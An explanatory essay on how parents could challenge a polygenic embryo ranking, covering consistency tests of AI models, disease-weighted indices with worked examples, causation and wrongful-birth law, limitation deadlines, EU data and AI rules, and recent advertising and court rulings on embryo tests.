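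Human review is more useful when the reviewer has information that the model lacks. For example, the couple may mention that a father, an aunt and a grandmother all developed diabetes in their early twenties. This pattern can point to a rare single-gene form of the disease, which a polygenic score for ordinary type 2 diabetes could miss. A counsellor who recognises the pattern can order a test for that gene in the parents and then in the embryos. This adds evidence that others can check, which is worth more than a personal feeling about the ranking.

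### Testing an AI for contradictions

The couple could also give both reports to a general AI model and ask which embryo to choose. They could check whether its replies contradict one another, but they would have no correct answer to compare them with.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr developed this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). They changed a question in a way that had a known effect on the right answer, even though the answer was unknown. A strong chess program gave opposite evaluations of positions that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, predicted that sports records would get worse in some years and better in others, although a record can only improve. An AI acting as a judge granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a serious crime to the defendant's criminal record.

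Similar tests would work on a company's ranking software or on an AI model that reads the reports.

| Change | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Submit A's data twice under different names | Both copies get the same score |
| List the embryos in reverse order | The recommendation stays the same |
| Remove E from the list | The other four keep their order |
| Lower C's diabetes risk and change nothing else | C does not fall in a combined ranking |
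| Ask for the risk by age 60 and the lifetime risk | The first is no higher than the second |

If an AI model recommends embryo A when A is listed first and embryo C when C is listed first, at least one recommendation is wrong, and the couple know this without waiting decades for the outcome. But a model can pass every consistency test and still fail to predict disease. If someone replaced the 7.3 million weights in a diabetes score with random numbers, the ranking would have no relation to diabetes. The software would still give the same result for the same DNA, keep the remaining embryos in order when one was removed, and convert scores to risks without contradiction.

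Consistency may still be a sign of a forecaster's general quality. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) measured contradictions by how much a trader could gain by betting against a model's stated probabilities. Models with fewer contradictions also tended to be more accurate when their forecasts were compared with the real outcomes. That is a reason to prefer a consistent AI model for a second opinion. However, the evidence comes from questions settled fairly soon and concerns averages over many forecasts, so it cannot show that one answer about embryo A is right.

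### How an index weighs diseases

C might also have come first for a reason unrelated to either diabetes score, such as the second company ranking the embryos on a combined index.

A common unit for the harm that each disease does is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which represents one lost year of healthy life. Campbell (2025) explains how the Global Burden of Disease project counted them in 2015. With an ideal life expectancy of 86.6 years, the death of a newborn costs 86.6 DALYs and a death at 20 costs 66.6. A year lived with an illness costs a fraction of a DALY, set by a disability weight between 0 for perfect health and 1 for a state as bad as death. For one case of a disease:

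DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with the disease × disability weight)

A company can multiply this figure by an embryo's risk of the disease and add up the results for all diseases. The sum is approximate, because someone who dies of a heart attack at 60 cannot also lose years to Alzheimer's at 80.

*Embryo selection and economic discounting*, a LessWrong post by Metacelsus (2026), describes such an index for the author's own embryos. Metacelsus objects that current indices weight heart disease heavily because it kills so many people today, although a boy born in 2027 would probably have no heart trouble until middle age, when treatment may be very different. Statins and blood pressure drugs already help, and newer weight-loss drugs have made type 2 diabetes less of a threat. These drugs will also become cheaper as their patents expire. Metacelsus therefore wants the weights to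 allow for medical progress.

### An example in which the order reverses

Suppose schizophrenia runs in the couple's family, and the index covers only that disease and diabetes. A has an 8% risk of diabetes and a 3.5% risk of schizophrenia. C's risks are 17% and 1.5%.

The harm per case in this example is invented. Diabetes begins at 45, has a disability weight of 0.1 for 35 years and shortens life by five years, which makes 8.5 DALYs. Schizophrenia begins at 25, has a weight of 0.4 for 45 years and shortens life by 15, which makes 33. The expected loss for each embryo is:

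A: (0.08 × 8.5) + (0.035 × 33) = 1.84

C: (0.17 × 8.5) + (0.015 × 33) = 1.94

A comes first by about a tenth of a healthy year. If new drugs halve the harm of diabetes by 2072, while schizophrenia stays as hard to treat as it is today, the expected loss falls to 1.50 for A and 1.22 for C, so C comes first.

| Assumption | DALYs per case of diabetes | DALYs per case of schizophrenia | Expected loss, A | Expected loss, C | First |
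|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's harm, no discounting | 8.5 | 33 | 1.84 | 1.94 | A |
| Medicine halves the harm of diabetes | 4.25 | 33 | 1.50 | 1.22 | C |
| Medicine halves the harm of both | 4.25 | 16.5 | 0.92 | 0.97 | A |
| Today's harm, each future year worth 3.5% less | 0.73 | 4.9 | 0.23 | 0.20 | C |

The last row assumes no medical progress and instead treats a healthy year as worth less the later it comes. Most of the harm from diabetes comes after 45, so this discounting reduces it more than the harm from schizophrenia. In this example, even a discount rate of 1.5% a year would put C first.

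These two reasons for discounting need different kinds of support. The prediction that drugs will halve the harm of diabetes by 2072 is a factual claim that may turn out false. The rate at which a later healthy year loses value is largely a moral choice. The speakers in York Health Economics Consortium's *The Social Discount Rate Shift* (2026) call the value of distant benefits a fundamental question in economic evaluation. An Astral Codex Ten post raises the related question of whether parents should compare the price of a ranking with what the money would be worth if invested until their child was 45. At the post's assumed return of 7% above inflation, it would grow about twentyfold. That could affect whether the couple buy a ranking, but it wouldn't change the order of the embryos.

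Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If E has a 33% risk of diabetes and a 4% risk of schizophrenia, it is worse than A on both, and no positive weights can put it ahead. A reviewer should check for this first, because an index that ranked E above A would contain an error whatever the couple valued.

### Whether the weights were the parents' own

Suppose the couple chose A on the first company's advice and now believe C was better. Nothing that happens to a child from A could settle this appeal, but a reviewer can find out whether the company told the couple which diseases the index covered, how much harm it assigned to each, and whether it discounted later years. The reviewer can also ask whether the couple could change those settings and whether anyone explained that the standard settings were a choice.

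The parents' own weights are harder to establish. Dolan (2026), in *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly*, reports on a study of 1,467 Americans. When asked in general terms, people favoured screening for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence. But when they had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. A company that asked its customers a general question could therefore get different weights from one that showed them pairs of embryos, and both could say they had followed the parents' wishes.

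A company could avoid some of this by printing the point at which the ranking changes. A's risk of diabetes is 9 points lower than C's, and its risk of schizophrenia is 2 points higher. A therefore ranks first unless a case of schizophrenia is more than 4.5 times as bad as a case of diabetes. The invented index put the ratio at 3.9. The couple may not know how to choose a disability weight or a discount rate, but they can probably say whether 4.5 seems too high or too low. If they had seen that figure before the transfer, they could have chosen C without disputing either company's science.

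## Who can appeal, by when, and what reviewers have decided

While all five embryos are still frozen, the couple can challenge the ranking without showing that it has harmed anyone. They only have to persuade the provider or the clinic to look again. To get damages after the birth, they would have to prove that a mistake caused an injury, and file before a deadline that may pass decades before the disease appears.

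### Parents before and after the transfer

Frozen embryos keep for years, so the couple can usually delay the transfer while a reviewer checks the tubes and reruns the calculation. The clinic charges for storage, and pregnancy becomes riskier as the mother gets older, but a few weeks' wait matters little compared with transferring the wrong embryo. The couple also have the most bargaining power before the transfer, because they can take their data to another company or ignore the ranking. In the United States, they have no general legal right to make the provider re-examine a result, so whether it must do so depends on the contract they signed.

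Parents who discover a mistake only after the birth can ask for a refund and a corrected ranking of any embryos still frozen. They may also be able to sue for wrongful birth, arguing that a careless test led them to have a child with a condition they would have avoided, and seek the extra cost of the illness. Many US states allow these claims and some forbid them.

Wrongful birth suits typically concern single-gene diseases such as cystic fibrosis. If a laboratory reports that an embryo is clear of the disease and the child has it, something has plainly gone wrong. With a polygenic score, the illness alone is very little evidence of a mistake, so the parents would need other evidence, such as the child's DNA matching the wrong embryo's file.

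A provider is also likely to be liable only for the risk it undertook to reduce. In *Khan v Meadows* (2021), the UK Supreme Court considered the case of a woman who had asked whether she carried a gene for haemophilia. Her doctor wrongly reassured her, and her son had both haemophilia and autism. She would have ended the pregnancy had she known about the haemophilia, but the doctor had to pay only the costs of the haemophilia. By the same reasoning, a company that ranked the couple's embryos for diabetes would probably owe them nothing if the child developed schizophrenia.

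### Whether the mistake caused the disease

Suppose the laboratory swaps two tubes, the clinic transfers B believing it is A, and the child develops diabetes at 45. Courts usually start with the "but for" test, under which the claimant has to show that the harm probably would not have happened without the mistake. A child from A would have had a 92% chance of never getting diabetes, so the claim passes this test.

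If the clinic had transferred E by mistake, the claim would pass with the same 92%, because that figure depends only on A. But transferring B instead of A raised the risk by 1.4 percentage points, while transferring E would have raised it by 25. The claim would also pass if the clinic had swapped two embryos that both had an 8% risk, although the swap would not have changed the child's prospects.

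The 92% figure is based on the assumption that the two possible lives are independent. Siblings share a home and many genes that the score misses, so a child from A would have been somewhat more likely to get diabetes if a child from B did. But even if those other causes correlated at 0.25 between siblings, A's chance of staying healthy would still be above 80% in both cases.

American courts often use a different calculation when someone blames a drug or a chemical for an illness. They divide the extra risk by the total risk:

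- B instead of A: 1.4 / 9.5 = 15%
- E instead of A: 25 / 33 = 76%

A result above 50% means that the exposure more than doubled the risk. In 1995 a federal appeals court required families who blamed birth defects on Bendectin, a morning sickness drug, to show that it had more than doubled the risk. Under that standard, the claim over B fails and the claim over E succeeds.

The two tests give different results because they rest on different assumptions about luck. Someone who took a drug would have had the same genes and habits without it, and might have fallen ill anyway. If a child from A would have had exactly the same luck as one from B, 85% of the children from B who got diabetes would also have got it had they come from A. But A and B would grow into different people, whose luck would be mostly separate. The "but for" test is therefore better for judging what would have happened to a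 child from A, but it is a poor measure of how much damage the laboratory did.

Some courts instead award damages for the chance that a mistake took away. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a widow claimed that a doctor had failed to diagnose her husband's stomach cancer, and the highest court in Massachusetts multiplied the full damages by the reduction in his chance of survival. In England, the House of Lords refused such damages by three votes to two in *Gregg v Scott* (2005), where a late cancer diagnosis had cut a man's chance of surviving for ten years from 42% to 25%.

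If a court valued a case of diabetes at $400,000, an invented figure, the lost chance would be worth $5,600 for the swap with B and $100,000 for the swap with E. The table shows what the laboratory would pay if it made the same mistake with 100 couples.

| | B instead of A | E instead of A |
|---|---|---|
| Children who develop diabetes | 9.5 | 33 |
| Extra cases due to the mistake | 1.4 | 25 |
| Cost of the extra cases | $0.56 million | $10 million |
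| Paid under the "but for" test | $3.8 million | $13.2 million |
| Paid if the risk must double | nothing | $13.2 million |
| Paid for lost chances, only to those who fall ill | $0.05 million | $3.3 million |
| Paid for lost chances, to every family | $0.56 million | $10 million |

Paying every family is the only one of these rules under which total payments match the cost of the extra cases, and nobody has to wait until 2072. It would also compensate 67 families in the E column whose children never get diabetes. Courts generally refuse to award damages for a raised risk when the claimant has no present injury, and the patient in the Massachusetts case had already died.

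### The grown child

The person who grows from B faces a further obstacle. If the laboratory had labelled the tubes correctly, the clinic would have transferred A, and this person would never have existed. Diabetes rarely makes a life worse than no life at all, so it is hard to say that the mistake left them worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, after Derek Parfit's discussion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). The parents don't face it, because they would have existed either way and would probably have had a child without diabetes.

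Parfit thought such choices could still be wrong. He suggested that if the same number of people will live in either case, the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This explains what is bad about the choice, but it doesn't identify a victim, and a court needs a claimant whom the mistake injured.

Seana Shiffrin and Elizabeth Harman argue that causing someone to suffer pain or illness can harm that person even if the only alternative was not to exist. But every life includes some pain and illness, so on this view all parents harm their children to some extent. Shiffrin accepts much of this, but a judge would need a way to distinguish the laboratory's mistake from ordinary parenthood.

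Most American courts reject a child's own claim, known as wrongful life, but California, Washington and New Jersey allow it in part. In *Turpin v. Sortini* (1982), the California Supreme Court let a girl who had inherited deafness claim the extra costs of her condition, such as special teaching and hearing equipment. It refused damages for being born deaf because it saw no rational way to compare her life with not existing.

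In England and Wales, the Congenital Disabilities (Civil Liability) Act 1976 seems to avoid the comparison. As amended, it lets a child sue if a disability results from a wrongful act "in the course of the selection" of an embryo, and it defines disability to include a predisposition to a future physical or mental defect. The child has no claim if a parent knew of the particular risk beforehand, but parents who had received A's figures wouldn't know that they were getting E. No court appears to have applied the provision to a polygenic score, and none may ever do so, because British clinics cannot lawfully offer the service.

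The non-identity problem does not arise if the complaint is about harm to someone who would have existed either way. For example, the biopsy might have injured embryo A, or the provider might have learned in 2050 that its diabetes score no longer worked and not told families. A person who had skipped blood tests because of the printed 8% could argue that a warning would have left them better off. They would still have to persuade a court that the provider owed a warning to someone who had never been its customer.

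### Deadlines and records

In *B.F. v. Reproductive Medicine Associates of New York* (2017), two couples sued a fertility clinic after they conceived with donated eggs and their children inherited fragile X syndrome, which causes intellectual disability. The clinic argued that the time limit of two and a half years for suing had started with the treatment. New York's highest court ruled that it started at birth, because until then no one could know whether the parents would face the extra costs of caring for a child with the condition.

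Nobody could know that about diabetes when a child from embryo A is born. The court started the clock at birth, though the same reasoning might seem to start it in 2072. The parents' time would run out when the child was two and a half. The table assumes a transfer in December 2026 and a birth in September 2027.

| Rule | Period | When it ends | Child's age |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal rules on keeping laboratory test reports | 2 years from the report | 2028 | 1 |
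| Wrongful birth claim in New York | 2½ years from birth | 2030 | 2 |
| Consumer claim under California's unfair competition law | 4 years | about 2030 | 3 |
| EU product liability, ordinary limit | 10 years from sale | 2036 | 9 |
| EU product liability, injury slow to appear | 25 years from sale | 2051 | 24 |
| EU rules on tracing human tissues and cells | 30 years from use | 2056 | 29 |
| Personal injury claim in England | 3 years from learning of the injury and its cause | about 2075 | about 48 |

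Type 1 diabetes often appears in childhood, so a family might meet the EU's ordinary limit. Schizophrenia usually begins by early adulthood and could begin before or after the 25-year limit. Type 2 diabetes that appears at 45 is too late for every deadline except England's, and most heart disease appears even later.

The two EU product liability limits come from a directive that applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and lets a court presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. This could help a family whose provider refuses to explain its software. But a court might not accept that a mistaken ranking caused the child's diabetes, or that the report is a product and not just information.

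A long time limit is little use if the laboratory has destroyed the evidence. The American two-year minimum covers the report and much of the data behind it, so a laboratory could delete both before the child's second birthday. Europe's 30-year rule is meant for tracing cells from donor to patient. Those records could help show whether the clinic used A or E, but they wouldn't necessarily include the weights or the software.

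Companies can also fail, as the genetic testing company 23andMe did when it filed for bankruptcy in March 2025. Its customers' data passed to a non-profit organisation that its co-founder controls. Privacy law may also give a company good reason to delete such data when it no longer needs them. A family that wants a later review therefore can't assume that others will keep the evidence. The couple's safest course is to ask for the raw data, the variant list and the report now, and keep copies for the child.

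### European rights to contest an automated decision

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to suit this dispute. It generally forbids fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Explicit consent is one exception, but someone who consented can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. The regulation also covers American companies that offer their services to people in the EU.

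In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice rejected a defence similar to the one a provider would make here, that it only gave advice and the parents made the decision. A German bank had refused someone a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave them a low score, and SCHUFA argued that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, applicants could not have got an explanation from anyone, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency would have had no duty to.

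Article 22 probably does not cover an ordinary embryo ranking. The couple may rely on their ranking as heavily as the bank relied on SCHUFA's score, but they are making their own decision, not having one imposed on them as the bank's applicant did. An embryo is unlikely to count as a person with its own rights under the article, and the couple will have made their choice before the child is born.

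It might apply if the clinic made the choice instead of the parents, for instance by refusing to transfer E because a program had flagged it. A grown child could also use it against an insurer that set a premium automatically from the old embryo score. That appeal would concern the insurer's decision in 2060, not the parents' choice in 2026.

In February 2025 the same court ruled on what kind of explanation people can demand. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that a company must explain how it used the person's data to reach the result, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough. One acceptable way may be to say how different data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the disputed material to a court or a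 regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

For the couple, such an explanation could state that B would have tied with A if its score had been only 0.08 units lower. They would learn far more from that than from a file of 7.3 million weights. But this duty to explain applies only to automated decisions, so they would first have to show that Article 22 covers their ranking. Their general right to a copy of their personal data doesn't depend on Article 22. It should cover their own DNA, and they have a good argument that it also covers data from embryos made with that DNA.

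Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation when a professional user of an AI system (a "deployer") makes a decision that seriously affects someone. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the article's start date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest, in the main rules for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers, but it did not propose changing the article's own start date.

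The date hardly matters here, because Article 86 covers only systems on a list that includes hiring, credit and policing but not embryo ranking. Ranking software could count as high-risk under the Act's separate rules for medical products, but Article 86 doesn't cover systems that qualify that way. The parents aren't deployers either, because the Act excludes people who use AI for personal purposes.

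### What regulators can do

In Britain, the main question is whether anyone may use the ranking at all. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 lets clinics test embryos only for listed purposes, such as finding a specific abnormality that carries a significant risk of serious illness. A general ranking by future health or intelligence is not on the list. Live Science reports that other countries, including Germany and France, also ban polygenic embryo selection, but that loopholes remain.

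The Guardian reported in December 2025 that patients of British clinics had used data protection law to request their embryos' raw data, which they sent to Herasight, an American company. They could then ask the clinic to transfer a particular embryo. These patients are in a weak position if they later want to appeal, because the British regulator can discipline a clinic but has little power over an American company, and the clinic never gave them a ranking.

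The United States has no comparable ban. The FDA tried to apply its medical device rules to tests that laboratories develop for their own use, but a federal court in Texas struck down the plan in March 2025, and the agency withdrew it that September. Federal laboratory standards cover whether a laboratory measures correctly, but not whether customers benefit. The FDA did review Embryo Predict, the tool that ranks embryos from microscope images, but companies can sell polygenic rankings without FDA review.

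Advertising law still applies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that makes health claims without adequate evidence, and it doesn't have to wait for a customer's child to fall ill. A competitor can also complain to the National Advertising Division (NAD), the advertising industry's own review body, which ruled on Nucleus in September 2026.

### The advertising ruling on Nucleus

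The advertising industry set up the National Advertising Division (NAD) in 1971 in response to calls for government regulation, according to the *Frequently Asked Questions* of BBB National Programs, the non-profit that runs it. Companies pay a fee to challenge a rival's claims, and NAD also opens cases itself. The couple could suggest a case, but NAD would not award them damages or recalculate their ranking. It can only recommend that a company change or withdraw its advertisements.

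On 11 September 2026, NAD found that Nucleus had not provided enough evidence for several claims about its embryo service, including that parents could pick the embryo with the highest adult IQ. The ruling also covered claims about disease risk, height and eye colour, according to The Biotech Times.

Nucleus's own figures show why the IQ claim goes too far. An r² of 19% gives a correlation of about 0.44 between siblings' scores and IQs, if siblings' IQs correlate at 0.5. With five embryos, the one with the highest score would then have the highest IQ a little under 40% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. The score could therefore be useful but still usually fail to pick the embryo with the highest IQ.

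NAD could decide this without any adult outcomes because the advertiser has the burden of proof. A challenger may submit evidence against a claim but doesn't have to prove it false, as BBB National Programs explains. Summaries or excerpts of test results are usually not enough, since NAD has to judge whether the tests are reliable. A company can submit trade secrets confidentially if it gives the challenger a detailed summary. In a lawsuit, the challenger would instead have to prove the claims false, according to the law firm Venable's *Advertising Law Tool Kit* (2026).

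Advertisers don't always lose. In March 2026 NAD ruled on Viome's home test for early mouth and throat cancer. BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain CancerDetect® Claims Supported* (2026) reports that Viome had a reasonable basis for some claims about detecting signs of cancer. NAD recommended changes to others, including comparisons of the test's sensitivity. A reviewer could likewise accept an embryo company's r² for diabetes and reject its promise about IQ.

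Nucleus said it would appeal to the National Advertising Review Board, and no result appears to be public as of early December 2026. If the board upholds the ruling, the company has five business days to agree to the recommendations, according to BBB National Programs. If it doesn't, the file goes to a government agency, typically the FTC. The process is voluntary, and the FTC would have to make its own case.

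The service continues in the meantime, and CBS News reported in December that Nucleus still says it can predict intelligence. Nucleus could keep offering that prediction even after a final ruling against its advertisements, as long as it described the accuracy fairly.

### The Colorado case

Customers who sued a chain of fertility clinics over another embryo test had to meet a very different standard. The test, PGT-A, checks whether an embryo has missing or extra chromosomes, and the case did not involve polygenic scores. In June 2026, the US District Court for the District of Colorado dismissed the proposed class action, *Tyman, et al. v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc., et al* (2026).

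The women said they had bought PGT-A because of false advertising. According to their complaint, the clinics claimed that the test was 95–98% accurate, raised the rate of live births and brought the risk of miscarriage below 5%. The women cited studies that they said contradicted these claims. According to an earlier account of the complaint, Law360's *Tyman et al v. CCRM Parent Holdings, Inc et al* (2025), they also accused the clinics of knowing the test was unreliable.

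Judge S. Kato Crews held that buying PGT-A because of the advertisements was not by itself an injury. To sue in a US federal court, people need standing, which means they must have suffered a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. None of the women alleged that her own test was wrong, that she had failed to become pregnant or that she had miscarried. The judge did not decide whether PGT-A works.

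The women argued that they had been denied "the benefit of their bargain", meaning they had paid for advantages they never received. Crews noted that the federal appeals court for Colorado has neither fully accepted nor rejected that theory. He followed courts elsewhere that require customers to show that the particular product they bought was defective or worth less than promised, so studies showing that a test fails for other people would not be enough.

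He relied on a nearly identical case in Delaware. Bloomberg Law's *Ovation Fertility Defeats Deceptive Genetic Test Marketing Suit* (2025) reports that a judge there also rejected a claim over PGT-A because the customers had not alleged a failed pregnancy or a miscarriage. A federal judge in California had dismissed another embryo-testing suit a few weeks earlier after finding the alleged misstatements too vague, according to Mealey's *False Advertising Suit Against IVF Embryo-Testing Company Dismissed* (2025).

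In July the Colorado women asked Crews to reconsider, arguing that the way the test works makes the ruling's burden "scientifically and practically impossible to satisfy", according to Mealey's *Women Ask Judge To Reconsider Order Dismissing Suit Alleging Faulty Embryo Tests* (2026). Their argument has merit for embryos that the test labels abnormal. Clinics seldom transfer these embryos, so patients seldom learn whether one would have become a healthy child. A second biopsy might not settle the question either, because cells from different parts of an embryo can have different chromosomes.

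The argument is weaker for embryos that the test labels normal, because a woman who had one transferred could report a miscarriage. The miscarriage wouldn't prove the test wrong, since many pregnancies with normal chromosomes fail, but she would have a personal injury to describe. A couple who chose embryo A for its low diabetes risk would have nothing similar to report for 45 years.

### Who had to prove what

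| | NAD and Nucleus | Colorado court and CCRM |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Polygenic scores and trait predictions | Chromosome test (PGT-A) |
| Who had the burden | The company had to support its claims | The customers had to allege an injury of their own |
| Did the reviewer assess the science? | Yes | No |
| Was a personal injury necessary? | No | Yes |
| What a successful challenge could bring | Changed advertisements | Possibly damages |

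Neither decision establishes how well its test works. NAD found that Nucleus's evidence did not support its advertising claims, but it did not find that the scores predict nothing. The Colorado court dismissed the case before anyone had to prove the accuracy of PGT-A. When the evidence is uncertain, the side with the burden of proof tends to lose, so the same doubtful claim could fail at NAD and survive a customer's lawsuit.

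Courts have good reasons to be stricter than NAD, which can only recommend new wording, while a class action could force a company to pay thousands of customers, including many who received what they wanted. But if a court requires a bad outcome as proof of injury, no customer could sue over a diabetes ranking until long after most deadlines had passed.

The invented couple might be able to satisfy the Colorado standard sooner, because they could make a specific complaint about their own purchase. PGT-A can be wrong for some patients and right for others, so a study of other patients is weak evidence about a particular result. But an overstated r² affects every report that uses it. If the couple's score has half the stated effect among siblings, their own report should have put A's risk at 14% instead of 8%, and they received about half the reduction they paid for.

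The provider would answer that A still ranks first, so the couple got the embryo they would have chosen anyway. The couple could respond by showing that a correct report would have led them to choose B or not to start IVF. The Colorado women also said that they would not have bought the test, but the judge considered that insufficient by itself, so the couple would do better to lead with the recalculated risks.

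The order in which the couple complains also matters. According to BBB National Programs, NAD closes a case when the same advertising claims are the subject of a pending lawsuit. If the couple sued first and lost for lack of standing, they could delay a review in which the company would have to produce its evidence.
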